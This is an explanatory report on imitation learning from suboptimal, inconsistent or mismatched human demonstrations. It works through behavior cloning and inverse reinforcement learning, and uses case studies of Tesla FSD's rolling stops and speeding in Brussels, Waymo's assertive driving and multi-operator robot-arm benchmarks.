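# When human demonstrations mislead: suboptimal, inconsistent and unlike teachers in imitation learning

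## What learning from human demonstrations assumes

Imitation learning is a family of machine learning methods that train a system, called the learner, on records of someone doing a task. Each record is called a demonstration, and it usually lists the situations the person faced and the action they took in each. The person is called the demonstrator, although a program can also fill that role. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Engineers have used these methods since the late 1980s, first to steer vehicles and later to fly helicopters and play video games. Training a language model to predict the next word of human text also fits this definition.

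People use demonstrations because showing a task is often easier than specifying it. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, needs a reward function, which scores situations or actions to represent what someone wants. The learner then looks for high-scoring behavior by trial and error. Many reward functions are hard to write down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup. If the reward function is careless, the learner can also score well in ways nobody intended, and trial and error is dangerous near people. Demonstrations let an engineer train the learner without a reward function, provided that someone can do the task.

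The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) divides imitation learning into two strategies. The learner can copy what the demonstrator did, or it can infer the demonstrator's goal and find its own way to reach it. In the book's example of a drive across a city, a policy that copies will turn right where the demonstrator turned right, but it has little information about what to do at an intersection the demonstrator never visited. A method that infers goals might learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also applies to streets outside the recordings.

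### Copying the actions

Behavior cloning is copying in its plainest form: given the situation, predict the demonstrator's action. Write the recorded pairs as (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ), with s for situation and a for action. Training then searches for the policy π that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximize over π: log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(aₙ | sₙ)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum and heavily penalizes a policy that gives a recorded action almost no chance.

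Suppose a hospital records a hundred visitors passing a hand sanitizer dispenser at the door of a ward. Seventy use it and thirty walk past. Let p be the probability that the policy gives to using the dispenser. Each visitor counts equally in the log-likelihood, 70 log p + 30 log(1 − p), which peaks where 70/p = 30/(1 − p), at p = 0.7. A policy that used the dispenser 99 times in 100 would suit the hospital far better, but it would score about −139 in natural logarithms, compared with −61 for the policy that used it 70 times in 100.

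The same calculation works for any number of actions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes minimizing this kind of loss as matching the demonstrators' observed action frequencies wherever there is data. The match is exact only if the model is flexible enough to represent those frequencies. The result also doesn't establish what happens in situations without data. Real camera images hardly ever repeat, so in practice a neural network pools situations that look alike and approximates the action frequencies among them. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, engineers often minimize the squared error instead. The best prediction is then the average of the demonstrated actions, which can be an action that no demonstrator ever took.

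### Inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of determining the reward function an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behavior and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this formulation to Stuart Russell. Early algorithms relied on the assumption that the behavior was optimal, but even then, a large set of reward functions could make the same behavior optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy. The set includes a reward of zero everywhere, because all behavior is equally good under it.

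Real people also make mistakes, and a method that takes every action to be optimal has no good way to absorb one. Researchers therefore usually adopt the noisily rational model, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and choosing well from then on. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the sum over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches one. Say a commuter has two routes to work, one of them better by one unit of value. The model predicts that the commuter takes the better route 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. A good part of the model's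 appeal is that it makes mistakes rarer the more value they lose.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give a more principled justification for the formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They derive it as the description that assumes the least about a person who settles, on average, for something within a fixed distance of the best. A larger distance means a lower β. They also apply the formula to whole demonstrations, treating each as a choice among all the courses of action the person could have shown. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls the formula the standard model of human decision-making.

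The learner applies Bayes' rule to the formula, giving more weight to reward functions that make the recorded actions probable and less to the others. β therefore sets how much the learner trusts the demonstrator. Ramachandran and Amir describe their version of it as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. Suppose the commuter takes the longer route one morning, and the learner is comparing two hypotheses, that this route is better by one unit (it might pass a good bakery) or that it is worse by one unit. At β = 5, that one observation shifts the odds toward the longer route being better by a factor of 148. At β = 1, the factor is 2.7. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β, which means trusting the demonstrator too much, is particularly harmful to the inferred reward.

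### Three assumptions about the demonstrators

Both strategies depend on facts about the people in the recordings.

The first assumption is that the demonstrations show the desired behavior. A boy who learns to type by watching his father type with two fingers will do the same. The father may be content with typing this way. Demonstrations are suboptimal when they fall short of the standard the training is meant to serve, which the demonstrator may never have had in mind.

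The demonstrations also have to agree with one another, because a mixture of good demonstrations can be worse than any one of them. In an office, one clerk might file letters by date and another by sender. Either system works on its own, but a trainee who copies both clerks equally will file half the letters each way, which makes them harder to find than under either system. One person can cause the same problem by doing a task differently when tired or after changing their mind.

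Finally, imitation learning assumes that the learner shares the demonstrator's senses, knowledge and physical abilities. Suppose a cook tastes the soup each day and adds salt when it needs some. An assistant who copies the cook but has no sense of taste will add salt about as often, but on the wrong days. The cook made no mistakes and was consistent, but the salting looks random to anyone who can't taste the soup. Differences in knowledge or physical ability can also make an action that is right for the demonstrator wrong for the learner. Such gaps are called human-agent asymmetry.

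Gammelli and colleagues warn their students that imitation may work poorly if the expert is suboptimal or inconsistent, and that a robot's body may be unable to perform a human's actions. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) likewise lists both mistakes and motions the robot cannot execute as problems with demonstrations. Yet according to *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), much research still assumes a single, near-optimal expert, and even some methods built for noisy data assume that most demonstrations are good. In *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?*, Muni, Derman and colleagues add that standard methods assume people maximize their average return and respond only to the present situation, while behavioral economists find that people care about risk and decide partly on past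 experience.

The noisily rational model relaxes this assumption only a little. It allows for random mistakes, but a mistake that someone repeats in the same way every time looks like a preference under the formula. This limits how far anyone can infer goals from behavior alone.

In this report, a set of demonstrations is aligned if it meets all three conditions. Whether it does depends on the people who made it, but nothing in the training objective depends on whether the conditions are met. The objective sums the log-probabilities of actions in given situations and has no term for whether an action was any good. If only thirty visitors had used the sanitizer and seventy had walked past, training would have run just as smoothly and ended at the same score of −61. Rajaraman and colleagues make the general point that the learner never observes a reward.

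The usual safeguards of machine learning do not help much either. Engineers normally test a model on data they kept out of training, but those recordings come from the same people, so a policy that shares the demonstrators' bad habits will predict their actions better than one that doesn't. More data of the same kind only makes the estimate of the 0.7 more precise. Theorists also use the demonstrator as the standard. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) measures a learner by how far it falls short of the demonstrator, and states that the demonstrator's policy is arbitrary and need not be optimal. This is a sensible way to study copying, but it means that a learner with zero error is exactly as good as the person it copied. In inverse reinforcement learning, the assumption is part of the formula that links behavior to value, which somebody has to choose before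 inference can start.

A check therefore needs information from outside the recordings. Gammelli and colleagues describe two simple versions. Engineers can rank the demonstrations by the reward they earned and train only on the top few percent, or they can multiply each term of the sum by how much better the action was than the average action in that situation. Both methods need a score, and engineers used demonstrations because such a score is hard to write. *Physical AI* recommends running the trained policy on the full task, because recordings may contain errors and a mix of operator styles. This takes less work than scoring every action, but someone still has to decide what counts as success.

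### Compounding error is a separate problem

Behavior cloning has another weakness, which appears even when the demonstrator is flawless. The learner trains on situations the demonstrator reached, but acts in situations it reaches itself. Suppose it slips with probability ε at each step of a task T steps long. A slip may put it in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it chooses badly and drifts further off. If it never recovers, a slip at step t spoils all the remaining steps, so the expected number of bad steps grows with T²ε, rather than with Tε as it would if slips were isolated. With one slip in a thousand steps, a task of 100 steps has almost 5 bad steps on average, and a task of 200 steps has almost 19. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed the standard remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to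 No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner acts, the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the learner retrains with these answers added to the data. This process is repeated. With DAgger, the error grows only in proportion to T, provided that the demonstrator could recover from a wrong move within a few steps. The paper tested the method in a racing game on a track that floats in space. More laps by a human expert did not reduce the falls of a driver trained by behavior cloning, because the expert's laps were much alike and did not show how to recover from an error. With DAgger, the driver stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

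Later work showed that how fast the error grows with the length of the task depends on the demonstrator and the kind of actions. Foster and colleagues proved that the log-probability objective achieves linear growth, without further queries to the demonstrator, if the demonstrator follows one deterministic rule throughout the task. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that if the right action for a given situation may change from step to step, no method can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even when it can query the demonstrator. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs continuous-action tasks where the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially, even though the demonstrator is simple and the system settles down by itself after a disturbance. Predicting several actions at a time can avoid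 this, as can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations.

All of these results concern how far the learner's behavior is from the demonstrator's, and an engineer can reduce that gap with a better model or more varied data. Bad, conflicting or ill-suited demonstrations would do harm even if the learner copied the demonstrator exactly. DAgger cannot remove that harm, because it asks the same demonstrator for more labels. For example, a driver who rolls through stop signs will recommend doing the same when asked about a thousand new junctions.

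## Self-driving cars that copy drivers' habits

Tesla's cars have rolled through stop signs for two different reasons, only one of which involves imitation. In 2020, the company's engineers programmed the software to do it. In 2023, a new version trained on recordings of human drivers did it even though no engineer had written an instruction for it. The behavior would look much the same to a bystander in both cases.

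### The rolling stop that engineers wrote

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system. The car steers, brakes and accelerates, while a person behind the wheel has to watch the road and take over when necessary. On October 20, 2020, Tesla sent a software update with a function called "rolling stop" to a small group of customers who were trying out a test version. The details are in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla later filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety.

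The function let a car pass through an all-way stop, an intersection where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without halting. The car came to a complete stop unless seven conditions held: the driver had enabled the function in the settings, the car was approaching an all-way stop, its speed was below 5.6 mph, the software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection, it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists, visibility was sufficient, and every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

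Anyone who has the list can dispute each threshold in a rule like this. The rule is also easy to remove. Tesla met with the regulator on January 10 and 19, 2022, decided on January 20 to recall all 53,822 cars that had the function, and switched it off with a software update.

According to Claims Journal, an insurance news site, the regulator cited federal law, which bars manufacturers from selling vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable safety risk, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe." The function, which drivers turned on by choosing an "Assertive" mode, also appeared to break state laws that require a full stop. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" because the car simply slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear, with no cars or pedestrians.

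Neither side had much evidence about accidents. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the function, but the test version had run on only a few thousand cars until the end of September 2021. Most of the recalled cars had therefore had it for less than four months, and only some of their drivers would have chosen the mode. The recall form states only that entering an intersection without stopping "may increase the risk of collision." The disagreement was about whether a car should do what the law requires or what a careful driver does when nobody is around.

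### The rolling stop learned from drivers

Up to version 11, many of the driving decisions in Tesla's FSD came from hand-written code. Elon Musk showed version 12 in August 2023 on a live-streamed drive through Palo Alto. According to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023), Musk said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ and version 12 had basically none. Version 12 had no code for slowing down at speed bumps, leaving room for cyclists or stopping at stop signs. It had learned to do these things from video of people driving Teslas.

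Tesla trained only on customers' driving that it judged to be good. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), in a passage that Greenspun quotes on his blog, describes a neural network planner that the company was developing in early 2023. A planner is the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. By then, the project had analyzed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. An engineer named Shroff explained that the system would not be limited to the skill of the average driver "because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well." Human labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained the network on the videos that met this standard. Isaacson does not mention version 12 in the passage, but the system Musk demonstrated in August 2023 fits the description.

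This applies the remedy of ranking demonstrations and keeping the best, with human grades in place of a reward function. Robotics teams filter their demonstrations in a similar way. Filtering can remove dangerous or clumsy driving, and Musk said during the drive that large amounts of mediocre data do not help. But it only removes what the graders mark down. Passengers give an Uber driver five stars for a smooth, prompt and considerate ride. Few would deduct a star because the driver rolled past a stop sign on an empty street, and some might even prefer it. A labeler could therefore follow Musk's instruction faithfully and still approve a clip of a rolling stop.

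If nearly all drivers roll through stop signs, a stricter labeler who rejected every clip of a rolling stop would discard nearly every recording of a stop sign, including those that are excellent in all other respects. The network needed a lot of data. Isaacson reports that it did not work well until it had trained on at least a million clips, and that it became really good after a million and a half.

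The demonstration suggests that the system did pick up rolling stops from human drivers. At one intersection the car slowed down at a stop sign, drove over the painted line and continued without halting. Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people actually stop, according to data Tesla had analyzed. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk had first put the figure at about 5% and that his companion corrected him. Kothari paraphrases Musk as saying that Tesla had "artificially" trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

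A car that imitates drivers would be expected to roll through stop signs, but one instance is weak evidence of how often this car did it. On the same drive, the car nearly went through a red light, and Musk had to intervene. Unlike the rolling stop, which looks like successful copying, this error looks like a failure to copy people, since drivers seldom run red lights.

### How much weight a full stop needs

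We can use Elluswamy's figure to work out how hard the habit is to remove. Suppose Tesla has recordings of 1,000 arrivals at stop signs, and the drivers stopped fully in 5 and rolled through in the other 995. Let p be the probability that the policy stops fully. As in the hand sanitizer example, a perfect clone matches the recordings, so p is 0.5%.

An engineer who wants a different result can make each full stop count w times in training. The objective becomes

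5w log p + 995 log(1 − p)

which peaks at p = 5w / (5w + 995). For the car to stop fully 95% of the time, w has to be 3,781. The same number comes out of the odds: the recordings contain one full stop for every 199 rolling stops, the engineer wants 19 for every one, and 19 × 199 = 3,781. For a car that stops fully 99% of the time, the weight rises to about 19,700.

These numbers are based on the assumption that 0.5% of arrivals end in a full stop. Notebookcheck's wording could also mean that 0.5% of drivers come to a complete stop at *every* sign, which would be a much milder claim. If the other 99.5% stopped fully a third of the time, about 34% of all arrivals would end in a full stop, and a weight of 37 would be enough. Elluswamy made the remark in passing, so the weight of nearly 3,800 is best treated as an illustration of what happens when good behavior is very rare.

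Large weights have a drawback. In the example, five recordings carry 95% of the total weight. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is 5.5, so the thousand recordings are worth about as much as five or six equally weighted ones. Anything else those five drivers did will also count thousands of times over. If one of them stopped to read a house number and then sat there for ten seconds, the car may learn to sit there too. A large fleet makes this problem manageable because it supplies more full stops. To find 10,000 of them, Tesla would have to search 2 million arrivals. Isaacson puts its fleet at almost 2 million cars, so about one arrival per car would be enough.

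More recordings help less if all the full stops happen when another car is crossing, which is when people tend to stop completely. The cameras record that car, so the network may learn to stop when there is cross traffic and roll when there isn't. Giving the full stops more weight then reinforces behavior that was already correct. At empty intersections there may be hardly any full stops to weight, and if there are none, multiplying by 3,781 changes nothing. Tesla would need to hire drivers to stop at empty intersections or write the rule by hand.

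All of this assumes that someone already knows which behavior is right. Before an engineer can give full stops more weight, someone has to decide that drivers should stop fully and find the recordings in which they did. This is not hard for stop signs, because the law requires a complete stop and the car records its own speed. But engineers who can pick out the right recordings automatically have most of what they need to write the rule directly, as Tesla's engineers did with the seven conditions of 2020. With such a rule, the car no longer needs the recordings to learn whether to stop, but it can still learn from them how early and how hard to brake, and where to halt if a hedge blocks the view.

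Many driving decisions have no clear rule like this, including how long to wait behind a cyclist on a narrow road before overtaking. Labelers have to use their own judgment, so the car will learn their preferences along with the driver's. Examples of a habit that nobody has thought to look for keep their ordinary weight of one. Drivers might, for instance, yield more readily to some pedestrians than to others. The rolling stop got attention because it breaks a well-known law and a regulator had already objected to it.

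### Speeding in Brussels

Many drivers speed, so speeding is an obvious place to look for the same effect. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in the Netherlands, and Belgium followed. In July, Johanna.be, a Brussels nonprofit that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested the system on the streets where they are most exposed.

The test covered about 400 km over three days in one Model 3. The car's settings matter because drivers can configure FSD to go faster. According to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026), the car ran version 14.2.2.6 in Standard mode, with the permitted excess over the speed limit set to zero and a function that adapts the maximum speed to the surroundings turned off.

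In Brussels, the car exceeded the speed limit on 16 of 29 street segments with a limit of 30 km/h. Its top speeds on those 16 segments averaged 44 km/h, which some news reports mistakenly gave as the car's average speed. It also exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 5 of 12 residential "home zones". According to the World Health Organization, cited in Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h.

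The group also tested the car on six cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to overtake cyclists. The car repeatedly began to overtake them, and the supervising driver had to break off several attempts. Johanna.be otherwise found the car cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and it often yielded before it had to.

The Belgian test does not show that copying drivers caused the speeding. Another good explanation is that the system had the wrong speed limit. Copying is still plausible, because a Tesla study published in September 2026, the same month as the Belgian report, found that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and travel at speeds matching the surrounding traffic, as a car that had learned its speed from people would.

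On roughly 90% of the segments, the car displayed a limit that was too high, usually 50 km/h. Often the screen first showed the correct 30 km/h sign and then went back to 50. Johanna.be concluded that the wrong limit contributed to the speeding, as did Lambert (2026) in *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones*. A car obeying a 50 km/h limit could reach 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone without having learned from speeding drivers.

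Tesla's trouble with speed limits also predates version 12. Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla recalled 362,758 cars that February because, among other faults, FSD could "respond insufficiently" to changing speed limits. This was before version 12 replaced version 11 and its hundreds of thousands of lines of code. A University of Queensland (2026) account of 100 days with the system also mentions trouble with limits that apply only at certain times, such as those in school zones. It says the car made some mistakes that an experienced driver would not. For example, the car weaved from side to side almost every time it crossed one small bridge, which is probably not a habit it copied from local drivers.

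Still, the wrong limit may not fully explain the speeding. If the 90% refers to the same 29 segments, the car displayed the wrong limit on about 26 of them but sped on only 16, so on at least ten it had the wrong limit and kept to 30 anyway. Narrow streets, parked cars or traffic could account for this, or the displayed limit may be only loosely connected to the speed the network sets. Measuring how fast ordinary drivers go on the same segments would help separate the explanations, since a copied habit should be weaker on streets where people keep to 30. It would also help to measure the car's speed once Tesla has corrected the displayed limit. If the car still drives at 44 km/h with a 30 on the screen, copying becomes much more likely.

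The cycle streets probably need a different explanation. On most roads, overtaking a cyclist with enough room is legal and sensible, so drivers who do it set a good example. Copying them goes wrong on a street where a special rule forbids overtaking, if the system does not notice what kind of street it is on. The car did not display the correct speed limit on any of the six cycle streets. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, quotes the Johanna.be report as concluding that FSD "neither recognizes nor appropriately responds to" the rules of such streets. Recording better drivers would not solve this unless the recordings included enough Belgian cycle streets.

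Part of the car's speed also comes from a product decision, as the rolling stop did in 2020. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organization, asks the European Commission and member states to reject the two speed settings that Johanna.be had set to zero or turned off. Those settings therefore can't explain the Belgian results, but on other cars they could cause speeding that looks learned.

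Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that RDW said it would consider the report as part of its monitoring. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry called FSD "a learning system" that adapts over time and said that the driver remains fully responsible. More learning would help if the car is misreading signs, because Tesla can check its readings against the signs, but if the cause is that people speed, more recordings of people will only reinforce the habit. It is also harder for drivers to take responsibility for their speed while the car's screen shows a limit of 50.

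The test shows that the failures happen, but it covered only one car, one software version and a selection of Belgian streets, so it can't establish how often FSD speeds in general. Landymore reports that around a dozen European countries had given FSD provisional approval by mid-November 2026.

### When driving like a person is the aim

There is a serious case for self-driving cars keeping some human driving habits. Other people on the road expect a car to behave as cars usually do, and one that follows every rule can hold up traffic.

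Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has made its cars drive more assertively. For years they were known in San Francisco for extreme politeness. A Waymo that reached an intersection at the same time as another car would wait, and one passenger sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the cars had begun to change lanes in tunnels, go around obstacles with little room to spare, and start moving as soon as a pedestrian had cleared the front of the vehicle. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco because cars that are too passive become disruptive.

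Ludwick's example is a delivery truck that has stopped in the lane. Crossing a double yellow line is illegal, but so is obstructing traffic, and a human driver would cross the line to go around the truck. Waymo's cars now do the same. Deleting every illegal maneuver from the demonstrations would remove the rolling stops, but it would also remove the examples of drivers going around the truck, which show what to do when two rules conflict.

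Rolling through a stop sign is different, because no other rule requires it. Waymo says its cars are designed to come to a full stop. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that a friend had seen a Waymo slow down at an intersection without quite stopping, but a secondhand report of one incident is weak evidence. A better-documented case occurred in San Bruno in September 2025, when a Waymo made a U-turn past a sign forbidding it, in front of two police officers. Ludwick would not comment on particular incidents. In its explanation, Waymo does not attribute the new driving style to imitation either. The company wanted assertive cars and updated its software to get them. A car may therefore drive like a New York taxi driver without having learned from one.

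Waymo reports that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers, over 100 million driverless miles in five cities. This is strong evidence for the safety of its cars overall, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the new driving style, because the total includes miles from the years when the cars drove more politely.

The resident with the secondhand story, Cossette Drossler, had mixed feelings about it. Drossler rolls through stop signs too, "only" when it is safe, and does not want to be stuck behind a Waymo making a full stop on a quiet street, but doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge the risk. This objection is more interesting than the legal one. A careful driver who rolls through a stop sign has looked both ways and decided that it is safe. The recording shows the roll, and perhaps the empty street, but the decision has to be inferred. A car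 that learned the roll without the judgment would usually do what Drossler does, but would sometimes do something much worse.

### Adding a reward to imitation

If neither the law nor the average driver is quite the right standard, a developer can use human recordings for most of the behavior and a reward function for the parts that matter most. An early large-scale example came from researchers at Waymo and Google. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu, Tucker and colleagues trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving with an objective of the form

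maximize over π: expected total reward + λ × (log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + log π(aₙ | sₙ))

The first part is reinforcement learning, in which the policy drives in simulation and loses reward when it collides or leaves the road. The second part is behavior cloning, and λ sets its weight. The researchers sorted their test scenarios by how likely a collision was. In easy scenarios, which the recordings covered well, imitation alone performed well. In the hardest ones, adding the reward reduced failures by more than 38%.

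That result is mainly about rare and dangerous situations, where a policy has few demonstrations to copy. It says less about ordinary bad habits, and the stop sign shows why. Suppose the policy earns a reward of r for every full stop, and imitation counts with a weight of one per arrival. It then maximizes

0.005 log p + 0.995 log(1 − p) + r × p

With no reward, p is 0.5%, as before. With r = 1, p rises to about 7%. Raising p to 95% takes a reward of about 20, so even someone who has written down the right rule must set its weight high enough to override the recordings.

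A penalty for collisions has far less effect. Suppose rolling through an empty intersection causes one additional crash in a million, and a crash reduces the reward by 1,000 units. A full stop then raises the expected reward by only 0.001, so p stays at about 0.5%. The car would get better at avoiding crashes but would still roll through stop signs, which Musk said it could do safely. Whether that is satisfactory depends on whether the goal was fewer crashes or obedience to the law.

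Later work relies more on reinforcement learning. *RAD* (Gao, Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lets a policy practice in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets, and keeps an imitation term that holds the policy close to human driving. The policy's collision rate was a third of that of methods based on imitation alone. The reward penalizes collisions, but also straying from the path that a human driver took through the same scene. A habit that all the drivers shared would therefore be rewarded as well as copied.

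## Robot arms taught by several people

Nearly all drivers roll through stop signs, so their recordings are at least consistent. But people who teach robots often do the same task in different ways, so a learner can fail even if every demonstration was good.

### The average of two good answers

Suppose people steer a wheeled robot past a crate that is 60 cm wide. 60% of them pass 1 m to the left of its center and 40% pass 1 m to the right. A learner that minimizes squared error chooses the position x, with left counted as negative, that minimizes

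0.6 (x + 1)² + 0.4 (x − 1)²

The average squared error is lowest at x = −0.2, 20 cm left of center, so the robot drives into the crate. The error there is 0.96, while a robot that always passed on the left would have an error of 1.6 but never crash. *Hyper-DP3* (2026), a paper on robot control, calls this problem mode-averaging and warns that it can make robots move unsafely.

The log-probability objective does not prevent the crash by itself. If the policy can only output a single bell curve over actions, the best-fitting curve is also centered 20 cm to the left. The policy must be able to give high probability to two separate actions and almost none to the actions between them.

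Diffusion policies have such a form. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) applied the technique behind many image generators to robots. In training, a program adds random noise to a demonstrated action, and a neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy action and the robot's situation. To choose an action, the robot starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in small steps until a usable action is left.

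The network also minimizes squared error, but it predicts the noise, and its prediction depends on where the noisy action lies. If the noise has a standard deviation of 50 cm, a noisy position 30 cm left of center has a 94% probability of coming from a left-hand demonstration, so the best estimate of the original position is 89 cm left. For a noisy position 30 cm right of center, the best estimate is 76 cm right. Removing noise therefore pulls the action toward one side, and the estimates approach 1 m from center as the noise shrinks. About 60% of attempts end up on the left and 40% on the right.

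Diffusion policies usually generate several actions at once, which helps the robot stay on the side it started toward. If it chose a side independently at each of five steps, with the same odds, it would stay on one side only 9% of the time. According to *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, robot policies increasingly use generative models like these to handle the variety in human demonstrations.

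In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a policy that minimized squared error with a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations. In a simulated task where a robot could push two blocks into two target zones in several valid ways, the diffusion policy succeeded 84% of the time and the squared-error policy 34%. The advantage depends on the task, since the diffusion policy did worse at fitting a peg into a tight hole, succeeding 54% of the time compared with 66% for the squared-error policy.

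A diffusion policy still copies bad demonstrations because, as *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) points out, its training is a form of behavior cloning. If a tenth of the demonstrators scrape the crate, the robot will scrape it about a tenth of the time. Yang and colleagues trained diffusion policies on mixtures of expert and poor demonstrations of sweeping a block to a target. With 23% expert data the robot succeeded in 66% of attempts, and with 84% in all of them. They raised the expert share by filtering the data more strictly, so the datasets also differed in size, but the form of the policy stayed the same.

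### One operator or six

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured what happens when several people teach the same robot arm. They recorded people controlling simulated arms remotely, and researchers still use the resulting benchmark, robomimic. One experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations of each task. For a second set, six operators gave 50 each. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced.

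The table compares plain behavior cloning, which uses only the current situation, with a version that also uses recent ones. The tasks are lifting a cube, moving a can to a bin, fitting a square nut onto a rod, and passing a hammer from one arm to another.

| Task | Plain cloning, one operator | Plain cloning, six operators | With memory, one operator | With memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
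| Cube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Can | 95.3% | 86.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Square nut | 78.7% | 52.7% | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| Hammer | 17.3% | 11.3% | 71.3% | 65.3% |

The six operators gave 50% more demonstrations than the single operator, yet the robots they taught did worse on the harder tasks, partly because some of the operators were less skilled. When the researchers trained plain cloning separately on 100 demonstrations from each pair of operators, the robot fitted the nut 58.7% of the time after learning from the experienced pair, 27.3% after the adequate pair and 22.0% after the inexperienced pair.

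Whether poor demonstrations do harm depends on the learner. Adding the inexperienced pair's 100 demonstrations to the experienced pair's 100 reduced plain cloning's success rate on the nut task from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised the success rate of a learner with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. One likely explanation is that a learner with memory can use recent movements to identify which method is in progress and continue with it instead of blending it with others. Quality still mattered for the learner with memory, which succeeded 74.0% of the time with 200 demonstrations from the adequate and experienced pairs, compared with 84.0% with 200 from the single operator.

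The averaging problem also appeared in these data. The version with memory could give high probability to several different actions. When the researchers made it output a single action instead, its success rate on the hammer task with six operators fell from about 65% to 27%.

All these figures come from the best version of each policy, which the researchers found by running many versions in the simulator. Picking the last version, or the one that best predicted held-out recordings, gave results 10% to 100% worse. Running every version on a real robot would take far too long.

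*Drifting Field Policy* (2026) notes that every demonstration in the six-operator set was successful. The less skilled operators only took longer, so good demonstrations can't be separated from bad ones by whether they succeeded. Mandlekar and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the recordings, with a reward for completing the task. One method fitted the nut only 14% of the time and another less than 1%.

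### Detours with a pattern

Many methods for learning from imperfect demonstrations treat people's mistakes as random noise added to good actions. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration Sidetracks*, tested this assumption on 40 recordings of people with no training in the task. The researchers had set up a robot arm in the atrium of a university building and recruited passers-by. Each person could practice with an Xbox controller for up to three minutes, then had one attempt to pick up a jar with the arm and pour its contents over ice cream. Thirty-three of the 40 succeeded.

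Robot experts then replayed the recordings and labeled four kinds of "sidetracks": exploration, mistakes, pauses of at least a second, and back-and-forth movements to line up the arm. Sidetracks took up about 48% of the recorded time, and each person averaged 14 of them. A model based on mostly good actions with occasional slips would fit these recordings badly.

The evidence that the sidetracks have structure is mixed. Windows around changes of subtask covered 40% of the time and contained 55% of the sidetracks, a moderate excess over chance. Fang and colleagues also report that 59% of mistakes and 52% of explorations happened within four seconds of such a change. But the task has seven phases, so four seconds on either side of each of the six changes would cover up to 48 of the average 84 seconds, or 57%, and chance alone could produce both figures. If the window was only four seconds long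 in total, as a caption in the paper suggests, chance would account for at most 29%.

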